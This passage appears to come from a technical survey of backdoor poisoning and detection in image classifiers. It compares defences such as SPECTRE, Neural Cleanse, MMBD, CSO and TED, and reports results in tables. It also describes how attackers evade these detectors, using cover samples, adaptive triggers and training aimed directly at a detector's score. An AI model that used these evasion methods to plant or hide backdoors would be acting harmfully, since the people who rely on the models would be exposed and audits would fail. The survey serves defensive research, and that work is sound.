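| ISSBA (invisible trigger, different for each picture) | 95.3% | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
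| Clean-label | 93.6% | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which removed at least 96% of the poison in all six earlier attacks. Retraining on the remaining data cut those attacks' success rates to between 0.8% and 7.7%. SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison in the adaptive attacks, and after retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%. Across all four defences, success rates after retraining ranged from 62.0% to 78.2% for Adaptive-Blend and from 93.1% to 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch.

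The zeros for Activation Clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence, because both tests also missed the ordinary Blend attack completely. The number of poisoned samples was close to the fewest these tests can detect. When the researchers doubled it to 300 for Blend, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of the poisoned samples and SCAn removed 94.7%.

In this experiment, Spectral Signatures removed 225 samples from each class. Removing 225 samples at random from the target class would have caught about 4% of the poison, so the 13.3% and 10.0% in the table are better than chance but far too low to disable the backdoor.

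SPECTRE also removed about 225 samples, but only from the class it ranked most suspicious. If it had picked the target class in the Adaptive-Patch runs, even removing that many samples at random would have caught six or seven poisoned ones each time. It caught none in three runs, so it probably picked the wrong class. If so, the attack defeated the first step, which is to find the class with two clusters.

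The pattern held on Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs from ImageNet. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples in two ordinary attacks and none in the adaptive ones, whose success rates were 60.8% and 85.7%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE caught neither adaptive attack, but it also missed Blend, TaCT and the input-aware attack, so its failure there can't be due entirely to the adaptive design.

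How many poisoned samples were removed also depended on the network. On VGG-16, a larger classifier, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of the poisoned samples in Adaptive-Blend and 53.3% in Adaptive-Patch, while the more sophisticated SPECTRE removed none. On MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures removed only about 3%.

Later work has found similar mixing in other settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plotted embeddings from a ResNet-18 under strengthened versions of both attacks, and the clean and triggered samples were highly entangled. The plots were made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, so they too could hide a remaining gap. *FLARE* (2024) reports that even BadNets and WaNet, which aren't designed to hide their embeddings, didn't consistently separate clean and triggered samples in any particular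 layer.

### What hides the poison, and at what cost

Qi and colleagues also tested the parts of Adaptive-Blend separately. Combined with their results for the ordinary Blend attack, this gives all four combinations:

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cover samples nor varied, weakened triggers | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
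| Varied, weakened triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Cover samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Cover samples contributed most to hiding the poison, but on their own they cut the attack success rate from 89.0% to 52.1%. Adding varied, weakened triggers raised it to 76.5% and hid the poison better. Two comparisons with other attacks also support the importance of cover samples for hiding poison. When Qi and colleagues used the triggers from Adaptive-Patch without cover samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. When they added cover samples to an existing attack that splits its trigger into separate pixels, the share SPECTRE removed fell from 64.0% to 10.0%.

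Adding cover samples weakens the attack. When Qi and colleagues added more of them while keeping 150 poisoned samples, the success rate of Adaptive-Blend fell steadily from 89.0% to 56.5%. SPECTRE's detection rate fell faster, from 67.3% to zero, so with some numbers of cover samples the attack was both hidden and fairly effective.

The number of poisoned samples also has to fall within a limited range. Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 poisoned samples, and both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000. Qi and colleagues argue that the trigger becomes so common that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover samples. Having more poisoned samples also makes any remaining gap between them and the clean ones easier to find. By the variance formula given earlier for Spectral Signatures, if the gap stays the same size, 1,000 poisoned samples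 beside 5,000 clean ones add about five times as much variance along it as 150 would.

However, poisoning fewer samples doesn't hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples when Blend used only 50. The success of the adaptive attacks also depends heavily on the dataset. At the same poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues later measured success rates for Adaptive-Patch ranging from 92.2% on CIFAR-10 to 0.3% on another dataset.

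The poisoned samples in the adaptive attacks aren't fully hidden. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, using labels that marked which samples were poisoned, and the two groups still differed along the direction it learned. The difference was much smaller than for the ordinary attacks, and some of it could be an artefact. Fitting a classifier to 150 poisoned samples in 64 dimensions and measuring the gap on the same samples can produce a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation by chance. Even a real gap would be of limited use to a defender, who doesn't have the labels needed to find that direction. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove the difference completely.

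### Backdoor distance

The evidence so far concerns particular attacks and particular tests. Three of the four researchers behind TaCT later tried to measure how detectable a backdoor is in general. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, compare two tasks: the one that a clean model performs and the one that the backdoored model performs. They describe each task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and an output y. The backdoor distance between the distributions P (clean) and B (backdoored) is

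d(P, B) = sup_h ( E_P[h(x, y)] − E_B[h(x, y)] )

where h can be any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. In other words, d is the largest difference in average score that any such function can achieve between the two tasks. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they are totally different. Someone who saw a single pair, equally likely to come from either task, could guess its origin correctly at most (1 + d)/2 of the time.

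The raw distance is usually tiny because triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a backdoor affects one class in ten, and that class has one triggered picture for every ten clean ones. Then only about 1% of all the pictures contain the trigger, so d can't be much above 0.01. To compare attacks fairly, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of inputs that the backdoor affects and by how often the attacker presents triggered ones. The adjusted distance also runs from about 0 to 1.

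The adjusted distance depends on how unusual triggered inputs would be in ordinary data and on how differently the clean and backdoored models respond to them. Making a trigger less visible mainly affects the first of these, and BadNets still had a distance of 0.98 on CIFAR-10. An attack whose training penalises differences between embeddings had a distance of 0.67. The researchers designed a new attack to reduce both factors, and its distance was 0.37.

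They then measured how well six detectors could tell backdoored models from clean ones. For each of six attacks on each of four datasets, they trained 200 backdoored models and compared them with 200 clean ones. They defined detectability as the accuracy of the best detector, rescaled so that 50% (guessing) became 0 and 100% became 1. Detectability had a correlation of 0.98 with the adjusted distance, and the two differed by 0.045 on average.

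The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the 24 results fall into three groups. Four of the attacks had distances between 0.92 and 1 on every dataset, one was around 0.65, and the new attack was around 0.38. Any measure that put those groups in the right order would have a high correlation. Within the groups, the relationship is weak or absent. For example, the new attack had its smallest distance, 0.35, on a dataset of faces, but detectors did best against it on that dataset.

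A second experiment avoided the clumps by varying the new attack's distance in nine steps on CIFAR-10. The correlation was again 0.98, but the experiment covered only one attack, one dataset and two detectors. For the backdoors that were harder to detect, the distance was consistently higher than the detectability, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that better detectors are possible. For the backdoors that were easiest to detect, the distance was lower than the detectability, which they attribute to errors in estimating the distance.

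A defender also cannot measure backdoor distance on a suspect model. Estimating it requires triggered inputs, a clean model for comparison and knowledge of how often the attacker used the trigger, and a defender who had all of these would already know about the backdoor.

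## Can a backdoor be found by measuring how easily inputs reach a class?

A defender who has only the finished network can still check whether one class is unusually easy to reach from every input. Defenders often do this by trying to recreate the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the network assign almost any image to that class.

### The smallest patch that works

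Most detectors of this kind build on Neural Cleanse. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that colour replaces the original. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. To test a class t, the defender uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise, over a set of clean images,

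ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident that x′ belongs to t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The first term favours triggers that work, and the second favours small ones. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse divides each size's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, scaled by 1.4826 as in SCAn. It flags a class if the result is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 14, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71 and the scaled deviation is 10.4, so the first class scores 5.5 and the second only 1.1.

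In the original experiments, the target class scored above 3 in all six backdoored networks, and no class in the matching clean networks reached 2. The search could succeed without recovering the attacker's own trigger. In one face-recognition network, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found an equally effective mask of size 311 in a different part of the picture. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, suggests that gradient descent finds such triggers because a backdoored network's output often changes little around a triggered input. Inputs close to the triggered one therefore work too, which gives the search a large region to find.

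A threshold of 2 is rather loose, though. If the mask sizes in clean networks followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall below it by chance. About 21% of clean networks with ten classes would then have at least one false alarm, as would about 60% of those with 40. One of the six backdoored networks recognised 1,283 people, so chance alone would produce about 29 false alarms, and Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 people.

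### Additive changes and margins

PT-RED runs a separate search for each pair of classes. For a source class s and a target class t, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look for the smallest change v that makes the network assign at least a chosen share π of the clean images of s to t:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to: share of images x in class s with f(x + v) = t is at least π

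The method adds v to the pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse overwrites them. Because it searches by pair, it can look for backdoors that work on one source class or on all of them, but it needs 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs. Some pairs of classes are close together in any network, so PT-RED adjusts for pairs that the network often confuses on clean images. It then checks whether 1/‖v‖ is abnormally large for any pair. In an early test on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), PT-RED detected all 25 backdoors and correctly identified both classes in 23 of them.

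MMBD doesn't try to reconstruct a trigger at all. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search the whole space of possible inputs for the one that wins class c by the largest margin:

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

where g_k(x) is the network's score for class k. The search begins from random pixels, and the winning input need not look like anything. MMBD repeats it from 30 starting points and keeps the largest margin. It needs no clean images, an advantage it shares with BARBIE.

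The target class should have the largest margin because the network overfits to the trigger. Photographs of birds vary in species, angle and lighting, whereas the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image. Overfitting to it raises the target class's score and lowers the others. For example, suppose a linear network classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. For a clean stop sign, the "stop" score then exceeds the "speed limit" score by at least τ. If the attacker adds a trigger to a copy of that image and labels it "speed limit", the "speed limit" score must be higher by at least τ. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference by at least 2τ. This is only a lower bound on the trigger's effect, and it doesn't rule out a large margin for a clean class.

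To decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is suspicious, MMBD fits a gamma distribution H to the margins of the other K − 1 classes and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

The p-value p is the probability that the largest of K − 1 draws from H would exceed r_max. MMBD reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, MMBD fits H to only nine numbers, and it flagged 13% of clean CIFAR-10 networks instead of the expected 5%. A threshold of 0.005 removed the false positives but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

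### Triggers that the search cannot describe

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED can find only the input changes that their formulas express. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several triggers and counted a detection only if the test also identified the correct target class.

| Test | Faint chessboard over the whole image | Single pixel | BadNets patch | Blended patch | Clean networks passed |
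|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 37% | 97% | 33% | 57% |
| PT-RED | 97% | 100% | 13% | 63% | 77% |
| MMBD | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

PT-RED does well on the two additive triggers but badly on the patch. Turning a dark pixel yellow takes a different addition from turning a bright one yellow, so no single small v reproduces a patch on every background. Running several tests can catch more kinds of trigger, but their false positives add up. PT-RED combined with ABS, a detector that suits patches, wrongly flagged a third of the clean networks.

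WaNet's trigger is even harder for these searches to find. It warps the image, so each pixel's new colour depends on its neighbours, an effect no fixed pattern and mask can reproduce. More recently, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) put a logic-gated backdoor into a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong class, "pencil sharpener", with a score of 3.05, well above the threshold. The trigger it recovered for that class worked on 0.03% of images.

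### Searching in other spaces

If the trigger has an unknown form, the defender can search for the form as well. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, pointed out that pixel searches miss triggers such as a change of image style. Four of the five researchers then generalised the Neural Cleanse formula in UNICORN:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t )

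The function φ converts the image into another representation, the mask and pattern (here t) modify that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN uses two small neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹ and trains them along with the mask and pattern.

A search this flexible could redraw any picture as a speed-limit sign, and a clean network would classify it as one too. UNICORN therefore requires the altered image to look like the original. It also keeps about 10% of the altered image's activations in a late layer, replaces the rest with activations from a different, randomly chosen image, and requires the network to still choose the target class. A real trigger is expected to determine the class whatever else the picture shows.

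*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on networks backdoored by eight attacks, including WaNet and photo filters, and the recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) later ran the same method on clean CIFAR-10 networks, flagging a network if the recovered trigger for any class worked more than 90% of the time. This gave false positives in 48% of runs, so the extra conditions didn't stop the search from finding effective triggers for classes with no backdoor.

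BTI-DBF, from 2024, first looks for the part of the embedding that the network needs to classify clean images correctly, and treats the rest as where a backdoor might be. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the rest of the embedding changes but the part needed for clean images does not. The suspected target is the class to which the network assigns the most altered images. There is always such a class, so the method by itself reports a backdoor in every network. Yang and colleagues tried a version that reports a backdoor only if all the altered images go to the same class. It still reported one in 60% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks, and it detected only 12% of BadNets backdoors.

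Feature-space searches also depend on how much the backdoor stands out. Xu, Liu and colleagues argued in *BAN* (2024) that BTI-DBF relies too heavily on backdoor features being easy to tell from ordinary ones. Their own detector, BAN, gets additional evidence by adding noise to the network's neurons, chosen to increase the errors on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored network, this noise tends to activate the backdoor, so the network assigns clean images to the target class. BAN's detection rate was about 10% higher than BTI-DBF's on average. Yang and colleagues did not include BAN in their comparison, which used much weaker backdoors than most earlier work.

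### Few poisoned images, few source classes

Papers that introduce a detector often test it on heavily poisoned networks. In the Neural Cleanse experiments with BadNets, 10% to 20% of the training images were poisoned. Yang and colleagues instead used roughly the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 images, and the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time when the trigger worked on every class. UNICORN detected 54% of these backdoors, compared with 95% at a poisoning rate of 5% in its original paper. BTI-DBF detected 72%, compared with 100%.

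Adding more poisoned data hardly changes the attack success rate, which is just the share of triggered inputs that cross the decision boundary. MMBD measures how far past the boundary an input can go, and training can keep increasing that distance long after the attack works. In a small two-dimensional example by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100, but the target class's margin stood out much more clearly with 100. Real attacks show the same pattern. For Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, MMBD detected none of the backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1% and 66% of them at a rate of 10%.

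Neural Cleanse can detect some source-specific backdoors, although in principle they should defeat it too. It looks for a change that works on images from all other classes, and a trigger that works only on stop signs doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it detected 94% of BadNets backdoors whose poisoned images all came from one source class. The trigger also changed the predictions for 54% of images from the other non-target classes, which is probably why Neural Cleanse gave this result. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, call this effect on other classes collateral damage, and argue that a good detector should assume nothing about the number of source classes.

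An attacker can reduce the collateral damage with cover samples, as Yang and colleagues did in what they call a mixed-label attack. For the single-pixel trigger, this cut the collateral damage from 36% to 4% and Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 78% to 10%. PT-RED, which searches each pair of classes separately, still detected 84%. Neural Cleanse can also search by pair, and Wang, Yao and colleagues detected a source-specific backdoor on handwritten digits that way, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes.

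MMBD's detection rate on the single-pixel trigger also fell, from 68% to 20%. The same explanation can't apply to MMBD, because it doesn't use images from any source class. Cover samples probably limit the margin that the trigger can produce by itself.

### Clean classes that are easy to reach

All of these tests compare classes with one another, so they also rely on the clean classes being about equally hard to reach. Suppose the network in the earlier example with ten masks is clean, and the smallest mask has size 50 instead of 14. The class with that mask scores 2.02, and Neural Cleanse wrongly reports a backdoor.

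*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 network for which Neural Cleanse recovered a "trigger" that looked like an actual aeroplane. As one would expect, adding it made the network predict "airplane". The paper also found near-perfect triggers for unpoisoned classes. It suggests repairing the suspect network first and using the repaired copy to guide the search for triggers.

MMBD can also flag clean networks. A clean network can become overconfident about a class with far more training images than the others, and in tests with severe imbalance MMBD wrongly flagged this as a backdoor. MMBD was also less accurate on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce. It correctly cleared 8 of 10 clean networks and detected 7 of 10 backdoored ones, while on spoken commands it classified all 20 networks correctly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud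 networks contain patterns that act as triggers even though no attacker put them there.

Clean classes that are easy to reach cause missed detections as well as false alarms. If a clean class such as "airplane" has a naturally large margin, the target class's margin may no longer be an outlier.

### Removing a class's own features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis proposed class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) to address this problem. A clean class's score comes entirely from its ordinary features, while the target class's score comes partly from the trigger. If the search can't use a class's ordinary features, it should have almost no way to raise a clean class's score, but it should still be able to raise the target class's score through the trigger.

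In a linear classifier, the argument is exact. The score of class k for a feature vector y is w_k · y. Without CSO, a test could look for the highest score that any vector of length 1 can reach:

l_k = max over ‖y‖ = 1 of w_k · y = ‖w_k‖

Now suppose that training has built each clean class's weights out of its own n training examples, with coefficients γᵢ ≥ 0:

w_k = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + γₙyₙ

CSO allows only vectors y at right angles to every one of those examples, so that yᵢ · y = 0 for all i. Then

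w_k · y = γ₁(y₁ · y) + … + γₙ(yₙ · y) = 0

and the highest score of every clean class is zero. The target class's weights have an extra term, αb, where b is a triggered example from another class and α is positive. Part of αb may be a combination of the target class's clean examples, and the restriction removes that part. What remains, b⊥, is at right angles to all of them. The best allowed vector points along b⊥, so

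l_t = ‖b⊥‖ > 0

For example, suppose a clean class has weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class has weights (0, 4, 2), where the last entry comes from the trigger. Without CSO, the clean class scores 5 and the target class 4.47, so the test would flag the wrong class. With CSO, the clean class scores 0 and the target class 2.

The proof needs two assumptions that often fail. One is that a class's weights contain only its own examples. The standard multiclass perceptron, a simple linear classifier, doesn't meet this assumption, although Yang and colleagues say multiclass perceptrons do. When it makes a mistake, it subtracts the example from the weights of the class it wrongly chose. Each class's weights then include other classes' examples, so CSO would shrink a clean class's score without bringing it to zero.

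The other assumption is that the class's clean examples leave some direction uncovered. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each class has 5,000 training images, which are generally enough to cover every direction in pixel space. A strict version of CSO would then reduce the target class's score to zero too.

For real networks, Yang and colleagues therefore replace the strict rule with a penalty and use only ten clean images per class. First they learn a mask v_t that picks out the class's own features: the network should classify the class's clean images well from the masked features and badly from the others. The penalty for a candidate input z is then

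C_t(z) = average over clean images x of class t of max(0, cos(S(z), v_t ⊙ S(x)))

where S gives the activations of the last convolutional layer and cos is cosine similarity. MMBD with CSO maximises the margin minus λ·C_t(z), and the margin it reaches is still the class's score. The same penalty can go into Neural Cleanse or PT-RED. It uses similarity to the target class in an unusual way, since the defender is steering a search away from the class instead of checking whether an input is near it.

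Detection depends heavily on the details of the formula. Without the maximum with 0, the search improves its score by pointing in the opposite direction from the class's features, and the detection rate for one-source BadNets backdoors fell from 96% to 70%. With one shared mask for all classes, the rate for the mixed-label version fell from 70% to 36%.

### How much it helps

Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each attack and ran every test five times on each, so a single network can account for 10 percentage points. These are the results for backdoors with one source class:

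| Attack | Poisoning rate | MMBD | MMBD with CSO | MMBD, mixed-label version | MMBD with CSO, mixed-label version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 66% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Chessboard | 0.2% | 32% | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Single pixel | 3% | 68% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Blend | 2% | 52% | 84% | 12% | 78% |
| Input-aware | 3% | 10% | 48% | – | – |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 36% | – | – |
| WaNet | 5% | 0% | 20% | – | – |

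CSO improved detection in every row, and the false positive rate on clean networks fell from 14% to 4%. It also fell from 24% to 14% on the traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet. If the test had simply reported backdoors more often, it would have produced more false positives. Neural Cleanse gained less from CSO, and its false positive rate on Tiny ImageNet fell from 90% to only 72%.

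The weak results at the bottom of the table don't all have the same cause. In the deepest layer measured, images with Bpp's trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the target class's own features, compared with 0.73 for clean images of the class. The penalty therefore probably suppresses much of the trigger's signal along with the ordinary features. But for WaNet the figures were 0.33 and 0.61, about as far apart as for BadNets. And when WaNet's trigger worked on all source classes, MMBD with CSO detected 88% of the backdoors at the same poisoning rate of 5%. WaNet therefore seems to escape detection because the attack is restricted to one source class, although CSO worked well against the single-pixel trigger, which was equally well confined to its source class.

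The mixed-label attack in the BadNets row used one cover sample for each mislabelled sample. With three cover samples for each, the detection rate fell from 70% to 46%, while the attack still succeeded 89% of the time. Detection also depended on the network's design. On a vision transformer, CSO raised the detection rate for BadNets from 42% to 78%, but detected only 20% of the mixed-label backdoors.

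### Attackers who know about the test

CSO assumes that trigger features and ordinary features are separable, so Yang and colleagues tested it against two attacks that make them harder to separate. The first was Adaptive-Blend, which had defeated SPECTRE and the other sample-level tests. MMBD with CSO detected it in 98% of runs. Hiding poisoned samples among clean ones evidently doesn't stop the target class from having an unusual margin.

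The second attack made the trigger from the target class's own features. With "dog" as the target, it blended parts of a dog's face into other pictures. The detection rate was 90% even when the face was blended in strongly enough for people to see it easily. In both attacks, however, the attacker could change only the training data.

Attackers who control the training are better at evading detection. MMBD with CSO, the improved detector, caught only 40% of backdoors trained in Tan and Shokri's way. Wang, Xiang and colleagues had already attacked MMBD's score directly by training a backdoored network to lower the target class's largest margin and raise those of the other classes. MMBD then gave a p-value of 0.34, far from suspicious, and the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The attack was slow. One pass through the training data took almost 11 hours, while an entire ordinary training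 run took 35 minutes. Yang and colleagues did not test CSO against this kind of attack.

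## Does following an input through every layer help?

Most of the sample-level tests described so far examine embeddings from a single layer, usually the last hidden one, but every layer produces an embedding. A stop sign with a yellow square should still resemble other stop signs in the early layers, and the network should start treating it as a speed limit sign only in later ones. A detector called TED looks for this switch. TED-LaST and TED++ are later methods meant to fix its weaknesses, and FLARE combines evidence from many layers to clean a training set.

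One distance measured at one layer can mislead a defender even when nobody has tried to hide the backdoor, which is a reason to use several layers even against simple attacks.

### How a distance can miss a large shift

Suppose an embedding has 512 coordinates that vary independently across clean inputs, each with a variance of 1. The difference between two random clean inputs then has a variance of 2 in each coordinate. Their squared distance averages 2 × 512 = 1,024, so they lie about 32 apart. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 1, because large differences in some coordinates offset small ones in others.

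The distances between random points become nearly equal, relative to their size, as the number of independent coordinates grows. This is called distance concentration. If a defender compares a new clean input with 50 clean reference inputs, the nearest will typically be about 30 away and the farthest about 34.

Now suppose that a trigger shifts an embedding by 5 units. With so many dimensions, the shift is usually almost at right angles to the line between the input and any particular reference input. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new distance is

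√(32² + 5²) ≈ 32.4

The distance has grown by 0.4, which is less than half its ordinary standard deviation. Along the direction of the shift, however, clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so the trigger has moved the input by 5 standard deviations. How well a test does depends on which of these quantities it measures:

| What the defender measures | Separation (standard deviations) | Triggered inputs caught at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
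|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a random clean input | 0.4 | about 10% | 0.61 |
| Distance to the centre of the clean inputs | 0.8 | about 20% | 0.71 |
| Position along the direction of the shift | 5 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 |

Mahalanobis distance doesn't help here because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which makes it the same as the ordinary distance to the centre. A distance adds up the differences in all 512 directions, and 511 of them contribute only noise. With two coordinates instead of 512, the same shift would be easy to detect, because it would raise the typical distance between two inputs from about 1.8 to about 5.2.

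Real embeddings are less extreme than this because their coordinates are correlated. A clean class may vary in far fewer than 512 directions, especially in the last layers, where training pulls each class together. Concentration depends on the number of these directions, so how much it weakens a test will differ between networks and layers.

### Layers, reference sets and all-to-all attacks

The best layer to examine also depends on the attack. *FLARE* includes plots of 2,000 CIFAR-10 training samples at several depths of a ResNet-18. For one version of the BadNets patch attack, the poisoned samples were separated from the clean ones in layers 6 and 10, but the gap shrank in deeper layers. For a similar version of WaNet, most layers showed no clear gap. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which layer to use.

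A small clean reference set adds its own error. In the 512-coordinate example, the average of *n* clean inputs is about √(512/n) units from the true centre, or 3.2 units with 50 inputs and 10.1 with five. With five inputs, the error is twice as large as the shift the defender is looking for.

Both of those plots show all-to-all attacks, which have no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each input to the next class on the list, and moves the last class to the first. If the classes have numbers from 0 to K − 1, an input of class y goes to

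(y + 1) mod K

Every class is then both a source and a target. This undermines tests such as SCAn and Neural Cleanse, which look for a class that differs from the others, because the attack has changed every class in the same way.

An all-to-all attack also changes what the network has to learn. A yellow square no longer determines the output by itself, because the network must recognise the original class to output the next one. The picture's ordinary content therefore shapes the embedding too, much as it does when an attacker uses cover samples. This lowers the attack's success rate. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the BadNets patch succeeded 100% of the time with one target class, but only 83.4% in its all-to-all version.

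Activation Clustering, which splits each class's samples into two groups, found 99.5% of the poisoned samples in the ordinary attack but only 0.04% in the all-to-all attack. In the all-to-all attack, it also flagged 10% of the clean images, as many as one class contains. Retraining on the remaining data lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 82.8%, about the loss expected from deleting a class, and the backdoor still worked 64.6% of the time.

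Model-level tests have the same difficulty. According to *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), most detectors that search for a trigger assume a single target class. UMD instead looks for the set of source-target class pairs involved in an attack, allowing any number of source classes and any target for each. It then checks whether the triggers it recovers for those pairs are unusual.

### Ranking neighbours instead of measuring distances

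*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (TED), by Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), starts from the observation that a triggered stop sign and a real speed limit sign look different at the input but get the same label at the output. The triggered sign's nearest neighbours must therefore change somewhere in between.

The defender needs *m* clean reference samples from each of the *c* classes. To test an input x, the defender first notes which class the network predicts. At each layer *l*, the defender sorts all c × m reference samples by their distance to x and finds the first one that belongs to the predicted class. Its position in the list is the rank K_l(x). The result is a sequence with one number for each layer:

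[K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose there are ten classes with 20 reference samples each. A clean speed limit sign might have the ranks 6, 3, 1, 1, 1, because other speed limit signs are near it almost from the start. A stop sign with the trigger might have the ranks 25, 30, 22, 9, 1, because its predicted class is "speed limit" but the reference stop signs are closer in the early layers. If the predicted class were unrelated to the input's position at some layer, the expected rank would be 201/21, or about 9.6.

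Mo and colleagues use ranks because distances from different layers aren't comparable. One layer may have thousands of activations and another a few hundred, so a distance of 30 could be large in one and small in the other. A rank of 30 out of 200 means the same thing in every layer.

The defender then computes the same sequence for every reference sample and fits a detector based on principal component analysis, which learns how the ranks of clean samples usually vary together. The detector flags any input whose sequence deviates from this pattern. The default threshold rejects 5% of the clean samples.

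TED needs no list of suspicious classes and no triggered examples. Unlike SCAn, it can test the first triggered query it receives. Because TED uses only the predicted class of each input, it should also work on all-to-all attacks, although its original tests included only single-target attacks.

### How well TED did at first

Mo and colleagues built a demanding attack, SSDT, to test this approach. It combines a source-specific backdoor with a different trigger for each picture, and the attacker controls the training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered pictures from the source class.

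| Test | Triggered source-class pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Triggered pictures from other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Beatrix | 90.0% | 4.2% | 46.7% |
| SCAn | 36.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The paper counts the last column as false alarms, since those pictures don't activate the backdoor. That is debatable, because someone who submits a picture with a trigger is probably attacking the system, and a defender might want to know. SCAn detected 99.5% of SSDT's triggered pictures on German traffic signs, so the attack doesn't always defeat tests that use one layer.

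Against older attacks, TED did about as well as tests designed for them, or slightly worse. It caught 91.6% of pictures from Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for Beatrix. It was less useful on text, where it caught about 92% of tweets containing a backdoor's trigger word but wrongly flagged 21% of clean ones.

How well TED detects a backdoor can depend on which layers it uses. In a four-layer network, its AUROC against one source-specific attack was 0.74 when it used only the convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and 0.98 when it used the other layers too. In a deeper network the choice mattered much less, and a random quarter of the convolutional layers was usually enough for an accuracy above 90%.

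The 5% threshold also makes a defender reject about one query in 20 when the network is clean. Mo and colleagues tried flagging only scores more than four standard deviations above the mean. This stricter rule flagged 0.7% of inputs to a clean network and still caught 92.4% of SSDT's triggered inputs.

Mo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, TED. An attacker can't directly train a network to produce normal ranks, because ranks change in jumps and so provide no usable gradient. They therefore trained with three substitute penalties. Two pulled triggered embeddings towards the target class, and the third made them resemble the target class in the first few layers. TED still caught every triggered input. With the third penalty, the ranks became irregular in the middle layers.

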